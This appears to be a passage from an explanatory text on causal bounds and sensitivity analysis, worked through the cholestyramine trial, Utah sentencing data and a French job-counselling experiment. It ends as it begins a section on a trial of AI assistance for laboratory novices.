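Ding and VanderWeele limit what they mean by "without assumptions" in their title. Saying that a hidden factor must reach a certain strength to explain an association requires no assumptions about that factor. But anyone who reports that the true risk ratio is at least 3.86 is assuming that a and b are at most 5. The formula covers only confounding, so misdiagnosed cancers or a biased choice of participants would need a separate analysis.

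### Limiting the change in the odds of treatment

Cornfield's approach works best for yes-or-no outcomes and risk ratios, as the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains. Many researchers find the range of an average effect with the marginal sensitivity model, which Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006. Tan (2022) defines the model precisely in *Model-assisted sensitivity analysis for treatment effects under unmeasured confounding*.

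Among people with the same recorded characteristics, treatment may still go mainly to those who would do well on it. A person's potential outcome under treatment, meaning how she would fare if treated, then helps predict whether she was treated. The model assumes that learning this outcome changes her odds of treatment by at most a factor of L. If L is 1, learning it doesn't change the odds, and there is no unobserved confounding.

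By Bayes' rule, the assumption also limits how much the treated and untreated groups can differ. Each possible outcome under treatment must be at least 1/L times and at most L times as common among untreated people as among treated people. Let m be the share of treated people who had a bad outcome, and q the share of untreated people who would have had one if treated. The limit on bad outcomes gives

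m/L ≤ q ≤ Lm

The limit on good outcomes gives

(1 − m)/L ≤ 1 − q ≤ L(1 − m)

Both must hold, so

max(m/L, 1 − L(1 − m)) ≤ q ≤ min(Lm, 1 − (1 − m)/L)

If 10% of treated people had a bad outcome and L is 2, the limit on bad outcomes puts q, the rate of bad outcomes the untreated would have had, between 0.05 and 0.20. The limit on good outcomes puts q between −0.8 and 0.55, which doesn't narrow the range.

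The table shows how this range changes with L. The last column applies the same formula to the Utah offenders to find how those who were confined would have behaved if left unconfined, and vice versa. Combining these results with the recorded outcomes gives the average effect of confinement on reoffending.

| L | Rate for the untreated if treated, when m = 0.1 | Average effect of confinement in Utah |
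|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 1.5 | 0.07 to 0.15 | 0.06 to 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.05 to 0.20 | −0.05 to 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.02 to 0.50 | −0.40 to 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.01 to 0.91 | −0.48 to 0.42 |
| No limit | 0 to 1 | −0.55 to 0.45 |

With L = 1 there is a single answer, which in Utah is the simple difference between the two groups. With no limit, the bound on q excludes no values, and the Utah range is the one Manski and Nagin calculated without assumptions about judges. Confinement increases reoffending on average as long as L is below about 1.8. If L is 1.5, the fraction harmed is at least 6%, because it can't be smaller than the average increase.

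The model also works for outcomes on a scale, such as income. To find the highest average the untreated could have had if treated, when L is 2, we take the outcomes of similar treated people and give the highest third a weight of 2 and the rest a weight of 1/2. *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* (2021), by Dorn and Guo, developed this idea into a method for calculating sharp bounds. The range is narrower when recorded characteristics predict outcomes well, because similar people's outcomes then vary less.

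The analyst has to estimate where the highest third begins for each kind of person. Mistakes in this step tend to make the range too wide rather than wrong. *Doubly-Valid/Doubly-Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Inference with Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) gives bounds that stay valid in large samples despite such mistakes, as long as the analyst has correctly modelled either the probability of treatment or the average outcome. *Doubly valid and doubly sharp sensitivity analysis to unobserved confounding* (2026) extends this approach to survival times.

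Researchers can also set a different limit for each of several treatments over time. *Sensitivity analysis for incremental effects* (2026), which includes an application to crime victims and later offending, uses one limit for a first exposure and another for a second. The uncertainty can accumulate across exposures. If both limits are 2, then among people who missed the first exposure, a particular outcome under two exposures could be up to four times as common as estimated from the observed data.

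Rosenbaum's limit applies to the odds of treatment for two people who differ in the hidden factor, while Tan's applies to one person's odds relative to the average for people who share her recorded characteristics. Under a limit of 2 in Tan's model, one person could have twice the average odds and another half the average, so Γ could be up to 4. A reader who sees "robust up to 2" needs to know which model the analyst used.

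### Choosing the limit

The main objection to all these methods is that the data don't determine the limit. The Utah records are equally consistent with L = 1 and L = 10, because the two values differ only in what they allow about how offenders would have behaved under sentences they did not receive. Anyone who reports the range for L = 1.5 as a guarantee is assuming that 1.5 is large enough.

An analyst can avoid choosing L by reporting the value at which her conclusion fails, but readers must then decide whether confounding that strong is plausible. Benchmarking helps them by comparing it with the influence of a factor she recorded, such as age. She estimates each person's odds of treatment with and without using age, and the change shows roughly how large L would have had to be if she had not recorded it. If age is the strongest known influence on treatment and changes the odds by at most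 a factor of 1.3, a conclusion that holds up to L = 3 looks fairly safe.

E-values allow a similar comparison. *Intervention–analog association between traditional Chinese medicine syndrome load and lipid/C-reactive protein biomarkers*, a single-centre patient study, compares the E-value of each result with the strength of the measured confounders.

In Utah, the number of earlier referrals gives a rough benchmark. Comparing offenders with the same number cuts the 18-point gap in reoffending to about 7 points on average, so a hidden factor of similar strength could account for the rest. A judge sees how a teenager behaves in court and whether his parents turn up, and either could be such a factor. For smoking, Cornfield and colleagues found no known factor nearly strong enough to explain the link with lung cancer.

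Benchmarking can mislead because a hidden factor may be stronger than every recorded one. Researchers usually try to record the most important factors, so this may be uncommon in a well-studied field. In a new field it is much harder to rule out, so a table of benchmarks could give false reassurance.

E-values are easy to calculate, which has also led to misuse. Blum and colleagues examined how published papers report E-values, and VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, accept that some of the papers misused them. One mistake is to put an odds ratio into the formula when the outcome is common. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* recommends taking the square root of the odds ratio first if at least 15% of people have the outcome. An odds ratio of 4 then gives an E-value of 3.4, instead of 7.5 without the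 correction.

More seriously, the E-value depends only on the risk ratio. Two studies that find a doubled risk have the same E-value, even if one adjusted for every known confounder and the other for none. It therefore means little until someone compares it with the strength of the factors the study left out.

VanderWeele and Mathur reply that leaving out E-values is often worse. Blum and colleagues also sampled 69 papers from the same journals that did not report E-values, and 52 of them did not discuss unmeasured confounding at all. VanderWeele and Mathur therefore propose guidelines for reporting E-values. This is a good reason to report an E-value rather than say nothing about unmeasured confounding, but not to treat a large E-value as proof. Readers can also calculate an E-value themselves from a published risk ratio, and *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (Zhang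 and Small, 2026) presents another method that requires only an estimate and its confidence interval.

A single limit may also be unrealistic because hidden confounding can be much stronger for some people than for others. *Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap* (2025) raises this problem for the version of Tan's model that limits how much the hidden factor itself can change the odds of treatment. Suppose judges always confine teenagers who have threatened a witness, and the court files do not mention threats. For those teenagers the odds of confinement are infinite, so no finite L is large enough, even if they make up only one case in a thousand. The paper proposes letting some proportion of people exceed the limit, including people who were certain to receive the treatment or certain not to. The analyst then has to justify that proportion as well as the limit.

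## A cholesterol drug trial with poor compliance: searching every compatible causal model

In the sentencing and smoking examples, narrowing the range required assumptions about judges or hidden causes. A randomised trial supplies firmer information, even if many patients don't follow their instructions. In the 1990s the computer scientists Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl showed how to calculate sharp bounds on a drug's average effect from such a trial by searching every causal model compatible with its data.

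Balke and Pearl's best-known example is cholestyramine, a drug that lowers cholesterol. The Lipid Research Clinics Coronary Primary Prevention Trial randomly assigned men to the drug or a placebo, and they used the records of 337 of these men. Pearl reduced each record to yes-or-no answers. A man counts as improved if his cholesterol fell by at least 28 points, and he counts as having taken the drug if he took more than a certain amount. Richardson (2022) gives the counts in *Instrumental Variables*.

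| Group | Took the drug | Improved | Did not improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo (172 men) | no | 14 | 158 |
| Drug (165 men) | no | 12 | 52 |
| Drug (165 men) | yes | 78 | 23 |

Of the men who took the drug, 77% improved, compared with 11% of those who did not. But the men in the drug group decided for themselves whether to take it, and those who took it may have differed from those who didn't in diet or health. The usual remedy is an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares the groups as randomised. In this trial, 55% of the drug group improved, compared with 8% of the placebo group, a difference of 46 points. This comparison is fair, but it measures the effect of offering the drug rather than of taking it.

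The two effects can differ greatly. Richardson describes a trial of ganciclovir, an antiviral drug, in 994 patients with advanced HIV. After the trial began, another study found that the drug cut infections by 49%, so the organisers let the placebo patients take it too. Those patients took it for 2.1 months on average, against 9.3 months in the treatment group. The analysis still compared the original groups, and *The Lancet* reported that the drug had failed.

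### Sixteen types of patient

Balke and Pearl make two assumptions. The first is that assignment was random, so the mix of patients in the two groups differs only by chance. The second is that assignment affects cholesterol only through whether a man takes the drug, an exclusion restriction like the one for court districts in Utah. The placebo helps make this plausible, because men who don't know which group they are in can't react to it. Balke and Pearl don't need to assume anything about why some men skipped the drug.

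As in the product experiment, hidden causes can only sort people into types. A man may take the drug only if assigned to it, never take it, always take it, or do the opposite of what he is told. He also responds in one of the same four ways as the users: the drug helps him, it harms him, he improves with or without it, or he improves in neither case. Together these make 16 types of patient, so any causal model of the trial can be described by the share of patients in each type, with the 16 shares adding up to 1.

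The data constrain these shares. A man in the placebo group who went without the drug and did not improve must either never take it or take it only if assigned to it. He must also be someone the drug would help or someone who never improves. Four types fit this description, so their shares must add up to 158/172, or 0.919. The trial gives eight such equations, one for each combination of assignment, drug use and outcome.

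The average effect is the share of men whom the drug would help minus the share whom it would harm. In *Counterfactual Probabilities* (1994), Balke and Pearl showed how to find its smallest and largest values with a linear program whose unknowns are the 16 shares. They also solved the program algebraically, so an analyst can put the observed frequencies into a formula. *Causal Bounds and Instruments* (2012) reaches the same bounds by a geometric argument that doesn't sort patients into types.

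*Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) reports the published range as 0.392 to 0.780. The counts above give 0.391 to 0.779, which differs only because of rounding. Although 38.8% of the drug group did not take the drug, Pearl concluded that it is guaranteed to raise the share of men who improve by at least 39 percentage points if everyone takes it.

Two populations that would both produce the trial's data show that the range cannot be any narrower. Nobody in the placebo group took the drug, so neither population includes people who would always take it or people who would do the opposite of what they are told.

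| Type of patient | Population with the smallest effect | Population with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Takes it if assigned, helped | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| Takes it if assigned, never improves | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Takes it if assigned, always improves | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Takes it if assigned, harmed | 0% | 0% |
| Never takes it, helped | 0% | 31.5% |
| Never takes it, never improves | 31.5% | 0% |
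| Never takes it, always improves | 0% | 7.3% |
| Never takes it, harmed | 7.3% | 0% |
| **Average effect of the drug** | **39.1 points** | **77.9 points** |

The populations differ only in how the drug would affect men who never take it. The trial data also show that the drug would harm at most 8.1% of men, the share who would improve without it.

### Why random assignment narrows the range

If an analyst treated the drug group as ordinary records, like those of the Utah courts, the range for the average effect would be −0.21 to 0.79. The placebo group alone would give −0.08 to 0.92. Both ranges have width 1 and include zero, as no-assumption bounds always do.

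Because assignment was random, however, both groups represent the same population. None of the placebo patients took the drug, and 8.1% of them improved, which gives the improvement rate without it. In the drug group, 47.3% took the drug and improved, while 38.8% never took it and might have improved if they had. Between 47.3% and 86.1% would therefore improve if everyone took it. Subtracting 8.1 gives the range of 39 to 78 percentage points.

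This range is 38.8 points wide, equal to the share of the drug group who skipped the drug. *Informative inference on the average treatment effect with instrumental variables* (2026) explains why. If nobody does the opposite of what they are told, the Balke–Pearl bounds come from filling in the best and worst possible outcomes for people who ignore their assignment. With full compliance, no outcomes would need filling in and the trial would give a single number. Persuading more patients to take their tablets therefore narrows the range.

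Recorded characteristics such as age can also narrow it. *Covariate-assisted bounds on causal effects with instrumental variables* (2023) proves that using them never widens the bounds. In a simulation from that paper, the adjusted bounds were very narrow and excluded zero, while the unadjusted bounds included it. But the recorded characteristics in that simulation completely determined who failed to comply, which is unlikely in a real trial.

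With only 337 men, chance matters much more than it did in Utah. Richardson finds all the frequencies that are plausible given the sample, discards those that contradict the assumptions, and calculates the bounds for the rest. The resulting 95% interval runs from 0.15 to 0.91, so Pearl's guarantee of 39 points falls to 15.

Another approach is to put a prior probability distribution on the 16 shares and update it with the data, which produces a single curve with a peak. Richardson warns against this. The shares have 15 free dimensions and the data determine only six, so the prior determines the rest. A small change to the prior can shift the answer, no matter how many patients the trial recruits.

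### When no mix of types fits

Sometimes no set of 16 shares satisfies the equations, so the identified set is empty. The cause is either chance or a false assumption, as with the Utah districts.

The cholestyramine trial came close to this. In the placebo group, 91.9% of men went without the drug and did not improve. In the drug group, 7.3% went without it and did improve. Under the assumptions, both figures describe the same population. No man can both improve and fail to improve without the drug, so the two figures cannot add up to more than 100%, and they add up to 99.1% before rounding. If two more of the men in the drug group who skipped the drug had improved, no causal model satisfying the assumptions would have reproduced the frequencies. Richardson lists four such inequalities, and a table of frequencies is compatible with the assumptions exactly when it satisfies all four.

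The narrow pass implies that only about 1.4% of the men who took the drug would have improved without it, because the assigned group's improvement rate without the drug has to match the placebo group's. Among men who skipped the drug, 19% improved. These men may have been 13 times as likely to improve on their own, but a simpler explanation is that some of them took too little of the drug to count as taking it, and that it helped. Assignment would then affect the cholesterol of men whose records show no drug use, which violates the exclusion restriction.

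Chance could also explain the pattern. Starting from even odds, Richardson calculates a 63% probability that the true frequencies satisfy the inequalities, which is weak support for a guarantee. The drug still works, because the 46-point difference between the randomised groups holds without the exclusion restriction, but the 39-point figure depends on that restriction.

A nearly refuted model can also produce very narrow bounds. Balke and Pearl illustrate their method with an invented lawsuit against a company that posts free samples of an antacid, PeptAid, to a tenth of the households in a city. Of the people who receive a sample, 81% develop ulcers in the following month, against 36% of the others. The bounds show that taking PeptAid lowers the ulcer rate by between 15 and 23 percentage points on average. But the plaintiff received a sample, took it and developed an ulcer, and the bounds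 put his chance of having developed one without taking it at 7% at most. PeptAid therefore almost certainly harmed him, even though it benefits the population on average, and the judge in the story rules in his favour.

The figures behind this result barely pass the test applied to the cholesterol trial, although Balke and Pearl present it as compelling evidence from almost no assumptions. Among people who received no sample, 32% did not take PeptAid and had no ulcer. Among people who received one, 67% did not take it and had an ulcer. These add up to 99%, so the ulcer rate without PeptAid must lie between 67% and 68%. This is a large part of the reason the range for the average effect is so narrow.

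The lawsuit also depends on the remaining 1%, which is the largest possible share of recipients who took PeptAid, developed an ulcer and would have developed one anyway. Dividing this 1% by the 14% who took PeptAid and developed an ulcer gives the plaintiff's 7%. If the 67% had been 69%, no mix of types would have fitted the data. A court should therefore ask whether the samples affected ulcers in some other way before it relies on the 7%. Anyone who reports a narrow range from such a model should also report how close the data came to refuting the model.

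### Every model on a given causal diagram

Sixteen types are enough for three yes-or-no variables arranged as in the trial. In *Partial Identification of Counterfactual Distributions*, Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim (2021) extend the method to any causal diagram, a drawing whose arrows run from causes to effects, as long as each observed variable has finitely many values. They prove that every causal model on the diagram has a counterpart, called a canonical causal model, with the same counterfactual probabilities. The hidden variables in a canonical model take only finitely many values. Searching all the canonical models therefore covers every model on the diagram, and each end of the range is attained by some model.

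The search grows quickly as variables have more causes. A yes-or-no variable with one yes-or-no cause can respond to it in four ways. With two causes there are 16 ways, with three there are 256, and with five there are more than four billion. To find how many values a hidden variable needs, we multiply these counts for all the observed variables that hidden causes link together. In the cholesterol trial that is 4 × 4, or 16.

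If the diagram contains several independent hidden causes, the program may also have to multiply their probabilities, which makes it nonlinear. Zhang and colleagues note that solving such a program can take exponentially long, so they provide a random-sampling method that approximates the bounds. Long sequences of decisions, as in the treatment of sepsis, make the problem worse. Bellot's software, partialid, uses a single linear program where his criterion allows it and harder methods elsewhere.

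### Automated bounds

Social scientists can use a program called autobounds instead of deriving bounds by hand. The user enters a causal question, a diagram, any further assumptions and the data, and the program searches for the smallest and largest answers consistent with them. The original version gave very wide confidence intervals. *Learning From Imperfect Research Designs* (Cooper, Duarte and colleagues, 2026) presents an improvement. In simulations, the new version makes the part of the interval that comes from sampling error 3.8 to 7.1 times narrower.

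They tried the program on published research. A study of bombing in Vietnam relied on an exclusion restriction, which researchers often call untestable. The program showed that no causal model satisfying the restriction could have produced the data. Another study used a randomised campaign that encouraged people to vote, and concluded that voting becomes a habit. That conclusion requires the campaign to affect voting in later elections only by getting people to vote in the first one. When Cooper and colleagues allowed even a slight direct effect, the data no longer supported the conclusion. In a study of racial bias in police use of force, the results depended mostly on the researchers' assumptions about whom officers choose to stop.

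These replications make a good case for automation because they show which assumption each conclusion depends on. But the program checks assumptions only against the data, and the user still has to draw the diagram. In a new field, there may be nobody who knows enough to draw it. *Partial Identification Under Causal Orders by Linear Programming* (Rossetto and Antonucci, 2026) uses only the order of events that the question implies. For example, someone who asks whether a patient would have recovered without a drug already assumes that taking the drug comes before recovering. This order is enough to get tight bounds from one linear program, although a full diagram generally gives narrower ones.

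To avoid solving a new program for each question, Bellot and Dhir (2026), in *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*, trained a neural network to predict the range of possible answers directly from data. The training datasets were simulated from randomly drawn canonical models. With 400 observations, the network's intervals had the same average width as those from Zhang and colleagues' sampling method, 0.63, and took 25 milliseconds to compute instead of 1.5 seconds. Bellot and Dhir tested the network only on pairs of yes-or-no variables, for which simple formulas already exist, and their proof that it finds the identified set assumes unlimited data and successful training. The network is more useful for exploring than for certifying, because users can't check its interval independently as they can a linear program's solution.

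If the range is too wide for a decision, the next step may be an experiment. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (Maringgele and Etesami, 2026) ranks experiments by how much they are guaranteed to narrow the range, whatever the result. In the paper's example, records alone put the share of people a treatment helps between 0 and 0.6. Giving the treatment to a random group guarantees a range no wider than 0.5, and so does withholding it from a random group. Doing both guarantees a range no wider than 0.4. A range can remain even after both experiments, because neither shows the same person's outcome with and without the treatment.

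The method also counts each assumption against the analyst's budget, and assumptions that are harder to defend use up more of it. With seven yes-or-no variables there are 16,384 candidate experiments, and choosing the best set within a budget is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. But in the paper's tests, quick checks of the diagram ruled out between 50% and 88% of candidates on average.

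### Outcomes on a continuous scale

Cholesterol is a continuous measurement, so Pearl had to turn it into a yes-or-no outcome to count types of patient. Newer methods avoid this for average effects. Cooper and colleagues divide the scale into bins, and their bounds approach the tightest possible as the bins get finer. Bellot and Chiappa, in *Towards Estimating Bounds on the Effect of Policies under Unobserved Confounding*, give formulas that bound the average result of a policy when the outcome lies between 0 and 1. These bounds are valid but not always the tightest possible.

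Saying what would have happened to particular people is much harder. Suppose a man's cholesterol fell by exactly 30 points on the drug. How far would it have fallen without the drug? *Partial Counterfactual Identification of Continuous Outcomes with a Curvature Sensitivity Model* (Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) studies such questions in models without hidden confounding, so the difficulties it describes would remain even in a perfect trial. Unless the analyst restricts the shape of the model, the bounds on the average answer for such men are uninformative, because they cover every outcome that is possible without the drug.

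To see why, suppose there are ten equally common levels of outcome, with or without the drug. The men who would be at any given level with the drug are a tenth of the population. Without the drug, they could be the tenth with the best outcomes or the tenth with the worst. With a hundred levels, they could be the best or the worst hundredth. A finer scale moves the two bounds closer to the extremes, so measuring more precisely widens the range.

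Melnychuk and colleagues respond by adding a sensitivity parameter. If two hidden traits determine a man's outcome on the drug, the combinations that produce a fall of exactly 30 points form a curve. The parameter limits how sharply such curves can bend. This gives informative bounds, and setting the limit to zero reproduces the single answers of earlier methods. As with the limits on hidden confounding, analysts cannot estimate this limit from the data. It is also harder to judge, because few people have a view on the curvature of a line through a space of unobserved traits, whereas a doctor may have one on how strongly age influences who takes a drug.

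A guarantee about a continuous outcome can instead use an average or a threshold. The trial limits the fraction harmed to 8.1% because Pearl had replaced each man's cholesterol reading with a yes or a no. That limit holds without any assumption about curvature, but it doesn't show how much worse off any harmed man would be.

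## How many people a job-counselling change could harm

In 2007 France tried two intensive counselling programmes for people at risk of long-term unemployment. The public employment service ran one, and the unemployment insurer paid private firms to run the other. In both, each adviser had at most 40 clients instead of about 120 and met them every week instead of every month. The public programme cost about €657 per person. Private firms earned between €900 and €3,947 per person, depending on whether the client found a job and kept it.

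*Private and Public Provision of Counseling to Job Seekers* (Behaghel, Crépon and Gurgand, 2014) reports an experiment that compared the two programmes with the standard service. A computer randomly assigned 43,977 newly unemployed people to one of the three. After six months, 23.0% of the standard group had left the unemployment register for a job. The figure was 3.2 percentage points higher for people offered the public programme and 1.8 points higher for those offered the private one.

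Replacing the private programme with the public one would save money and, if anything, get more people into work. Kallus used the same data to ask how many people the change could harm, meaning how many would find a job within six months under the private programme but not under the public one.

### Bounds for each kind of person

The formula from the product experiment puts the fraction harmed between 0 and 0.248, given success rates of 24.8% under the private programme and 26.2% under the public one. The French records also include details such as each person's age, education and previous occupation, which can narrow this range.

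Suppose we divide people into groups by these characteristics. Assignment was random, so the formula holds within each group, where p is the group's success rate under the old programme and q its rate under the new one. Averaging over the groups, weighted by their size, gives

lower bound = average of max(0, p − q)

upper bound = average of min(p, 1 − q)

For the lower bound, we average the losses across all groups, counting zero for any group that doesn't do worse under the new programme, so one group's gains can't cancel another's losses. For the upper bound, we take the smaller of the old success rate and the new failure rate in each group.

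Kallus proves that these bounds are sharp when people are grouped by all the recorded characteristics. For each group, he constructs a mix of the four kinds of user from the product experiment. This mix reproduces the group's data and attains the group's bound. Nobody belongs to two groups, so all the groups can reach their upper bounds at once, or all their lower bounds. Mixing these two populations in different proportions gives every value in between.

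Here is an invented example with two groups of equal size.

| Group | Old success rate | New success rate | Fraction harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger people | 20% | 40% | 0 to 0.20 |
| Older people | 40% | 30% | 0.10 to 0.40 |
| Average of the two groups | 30% | 35% | 0.05 to 0.30 |
| Everyone, ignoring age | 30% | 35% | 0 to 0.30 |

Success fell by 10 points among the older half of people, so the change harmed at least 10% of them, or 5% of everyone. If we ignore age, the change looks like an improvement that may have harmed nobody.

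The upper bound, however, stays at 0.30. In both groups the old success rate is smaller than the new failure rate, so each group's upper bound is its old success rate, and these average to the overall old success rate. Dividing people into groups lowers the upper bound only if the old success rate is the smaller of the two rates in some groups and the new failure rate is the smaller in others. The new failure rate is smaller when a group's two success rates add up to more than 100%.

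### When the range shrinks to one number

As in the product experiment, the width of each group's range is the smallest of the four success and failure rates. The overall width is the average of these widths, so it is zero only if every group's width is zero. This gives Kallus's theorem that the data determine the fraction harmed exactly only if, for every kind of person whose programme would change, the outcome under at least one of the two programmes is completely predictable. For example, the change cannot harm people of a kind who never find work under the old programme, and if they never find work under the new one, it harms everyone who would have found work under the old.

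Kallus's simulation shows how the range narrows as predictions improve. It has four equally common types of people: those who tend to succeed under both versions, those who tend to fail under both, those who do better under the new version and those who do better under the old. A single setting controls how strong these tendencies are. The table follows from his equations.

| How often each person's likelier outcome occurs | Fraction harmed |
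|---|---|
| 50% | 0 to 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.125 to 0.375 |
| 90% | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| 99% | 0.245 to 0.255 |
| 100% | 0.25 |

In the first row, the characteristics don't help predict the outcome, and the range is the same as in the half-and-half example. In the last row, they fully determine the outcome, and exactly a quarter of people are worse off. Even at 90%, which would be remarkably high for predicting whether someone finds a job, the upper bound is one and a half times the lower.

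### What the French records show

Without personal characteristics, the rates published by Behaghel and colleagues give the following ranges.

| Change | Old success rate | New success rate | Fraction harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard to public | 23.0% | 26.2% | 0 to 0.230 |
| Standard to private | 23.0% | 24.8% | 0 to 0.230 |
| Private to public | 24.8% | 26.2% | 0 to 0.248 |
| Public to private | 26.2% | 24.8% | 0.014 to 0.262 |
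| Private to standard | 24.8% | 23.0% | 0.018 to 0.248 |
| Public to standard | 26.2% | 23.0% | 0.032 to 0.262 |

Kallus then added the characteristics, and the lower bound rose from zero to a positive number for the first three changes, all of which raise the average success rate. The highest estimated lower bound among the six changes was roughly 0.06. The upper bounds stayed between about 0.22 and 0.26. The invented example shows why they barely moved. Only about a quarter of job seekers found work, so few kinds of person can have had success rates under the two programmes that added up to more than 100%.

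A lower bound above zero proves that the change harms somebody, whatever the relationship between people's two potential outcomes. For these three changes, the averages alone could not prove this. The bound does not show which individuals the change harmed. Kallus suggests starting with the groups whose success rate falls, but some of their members will have gained and some members of other groups will have lost.

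Sampling error could produce a false positive here, because an analyst who searches many groups for those that did worse will find some that did so by chance. The highest of several estimated bounds was too high in the Utah study for a similar reason. Kallus therefore uses one part of the data to predict which people lose and another part to measure how much they lost. If the prediction is wrong, the measured loss is too small, so the lower bound is lower than necessary but still valid. The 95% confidence limits for the three lower bounds were also above zero.

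A policy that gives each kind of person whichever programme works better for them on average could still harm some people. The data can never show that it does, because the lower bound on the share of people harmed is always zero. But for each pair of French programmes, the upper bound is between 20% and 24%, so the policy could put up to that share of people in the programme that is worse for them.

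The fraction harmed doesn't measure how much each person loses, which also matters for an outcome like income. *Treatment Effect Risk* (Kallus, 2023) bounds the average effect on the worst-affected tenth of people, or any other share. In its example, the same trial data are consistent with no effect on anyone and with an average loss of 3.5 standard deviations among the worst-affected tenth. Personal characteristics narrow the range of possible effects here too, because the average effect on the worst-affected tenth must be at least as bad as the average effect on the tenth with the worst predicted effects. Kallus also applied this method to the French data and found a small average benefit but a negative effect on a substantial part of the population.

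### Offers, missing outcomes and other people's jobs

These figures describe the effect of offering a programme. Only 32% of people offered the public programme entered it, and 40% of those offered the private one. If we assume that an offer makes no difference to someone who turns it down, everyone harmed by the offer of the public programme must be among the 32% who entered. About 20% of them would have found a job without the offer, so the upper bound on the share of people harmed falls from 23% to about 6%.

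This assumption is the exclusion restriction from the cholesterol trial, and it lowers the upper bound far more than all the personal characteristics did. It would fail if advisers gave less help to people who had refused the programme. It also gives no information about the effect of forcing everyone to take part, because the experiment does not show how those who refused would have fared.

The bounds also depend on the choice of outcome. Behaghel and colleagues also counted people who had found substantial work while still registered as unemployed. By that measure, 35.8% of the standard group succeeded, and the upper bound on the share of people harmed by moving from standard to public help rises from 0.230 to 0.358. Even after a telephone survey, the reason for leaving the register was unknown for 9% of job seekers at the end of the year. The researchers treated these cases as random.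 Bounds that avoided this assumption would be wider.

A more basic problem is that people compete for jobs. If counselling helps one person get a job that someone else would have got, it harms that other person, who may not have been in the experiment. Behaghel and colleagues warn that this could make the benefits look larger than they are. The bounds on harm don't account for this competition either, because Kallus assumes that nobody's outcome depends on anyone else's programme.

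### Four groups are enough

With dozens of characteristics, there are more possible groups than people. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* shows that four groups are enough to reach the sharp bounds.

This is because the term that sets the lower bound depends only on whether p is larger than q, and the term that sets the upper bound depends only on whether p is larger than 1 − q. These two comparisons sort everybody into four groups. Within a group, the same term sets each bound for every member, so averaging over the group doesn't loosen the bounds. An analyst has to predict which group each person belongs to, but can then estimate each group's success rates by counting.

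If the predictions are poor, the range is wider than necessary but still correct. It relies on no untestable assumption beyond random assignment, and an auditor could repeat the count without understanding the prediction software. Splitting the groups further never widens the true range, but it makes the estimates less reliable because the estimated range tends to be too narrow when each group has few people.

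Earlier methods obtained a single number by assuming that a person's two potential outcomes are independent once we know her characteristics. For the change from standard to public help, ignoring characteristics, this gives 0.230 × 0.738, or 17%. A weaker assumption is that people who do well under one programme are at least as likely as everyone else to do well under the other. Under this assumption, 17% is only an upper bound. The assumption sounds reasonable for job seekers, but no experiment can test it.

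Bounds can also be used to decide whom to treat. *Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates* (2025) develops rules for choosing treatments based on personal characteristics while controlling the harm rate, and gives three strategies for cases where only bounds on that rate are available. The most cautious approach would be to keep the upper bound at or below the limit. In the invented example above, giving the new programme only to the younger half would just meet a limit of 10%, because it would harm at most 20% of them, which is 10% of everyone.

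### Direct and indirect harm

A treatment can harm people directly or indirectly. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a cancer drug with toxic side effects. The drug harms a patient directly if she would be worse off on it than under standard care, even with toxicity held at its standard-care level. It harms her indirectly if the change in toxicity makes her worse off than she would be on the drug without that change.

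The two kinds of harm do not add up to the total. Yan and colleagues describe a population with two equally large groups:

| Group | Standard care | Drug, toxicity as under standard care | Drug, with its actual toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | well | ill | well |
| Second half | ill | well | ill |

Nobody ends up worse off on the drug than under standard care, so the total fraction harmed is zero. Yet the drug directly harms the first half and indirectly harms the second. Removing the drug's effect on toxicity would help the second half but make the first half ill, so a guarantee that the original drug harmed nobody would not apply to the modified one.

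These bounds require more assumptions than bounds on total harm. The middle column describes a combination that never occurs, because a patient on the drug has the toxicity the drug gives her. To estimate how common each outcome would be in that column, Yan and colleagues assume that no unrecorded factor influences both toxicity and health. Randomly assigning the drug does not ensure this, because it does not randomize toxicity.

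Their upper bound is also looser than necessary for yes-or-no outcomes, because it counts people whose outcome would not change as possibly harmed. If the success rate is 50% under both options, their bound is 1 instead of 0.5. For yes-or-no outcomes, putting the estimated success rates into Kallus's formula would be better.

### Rare harms and common ones

The fraction harmed cannot exceed the rate of bad outcomes under the new action, so the range is narrow when bad outcomes are rare, as with the product that failed one user in a thousand. This limit is of little use when bad outcomes are common. In France, 74% of people offered the public programme had not left the register for a job after six months, and the success rate under the old action gave a more useful limit.

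This limit requires no causal model, control group or random assignment. Once everyone is using a new system, the operator can count the users who did badly. The limit holds even if users affect one another, as long as the count includes everyone the guarantee covers. A count of only the counsellor's clients would miss people who lost a job to a better-counselled client.

The count must also cover every bad outcome of the relevant kind, even those that appear years later. Rare outcomes take a lot of data to measure. For example, a tester who sees no failures needs about 3,000 independent trials to show with 95% confidence that a system fails fewer than one user in a thousand.

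A narrow range for the fraction of people harmed can still leave open whether a system harmed a particular person. Suppose one user in a thousand does badly with the system, and one in a thousand would do badly without it. The fraction harmed is then between 0 and 0.001, so the system may have caused none of the bad outcomes or all of them. This is a good guarantee for someone who wants to limit total harm, but it barely helps a court decide whether the system injured a particular user. With 100 million users, up to 100,000 people could be harmed, and whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the harm is.

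### AI help for laboratory novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether AI helps people with little laboratory experience carry out biology tasks that someone could misuse. The same formula applies to this trial, except that the outcome to worry about is success at the tasks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to have access to AI models and the internet, and 76 to have the internet alone. After eight weeks, 4 of the 77 (5.2%) had completed the core set of tasks, against 5 of the 76 (6.6%).

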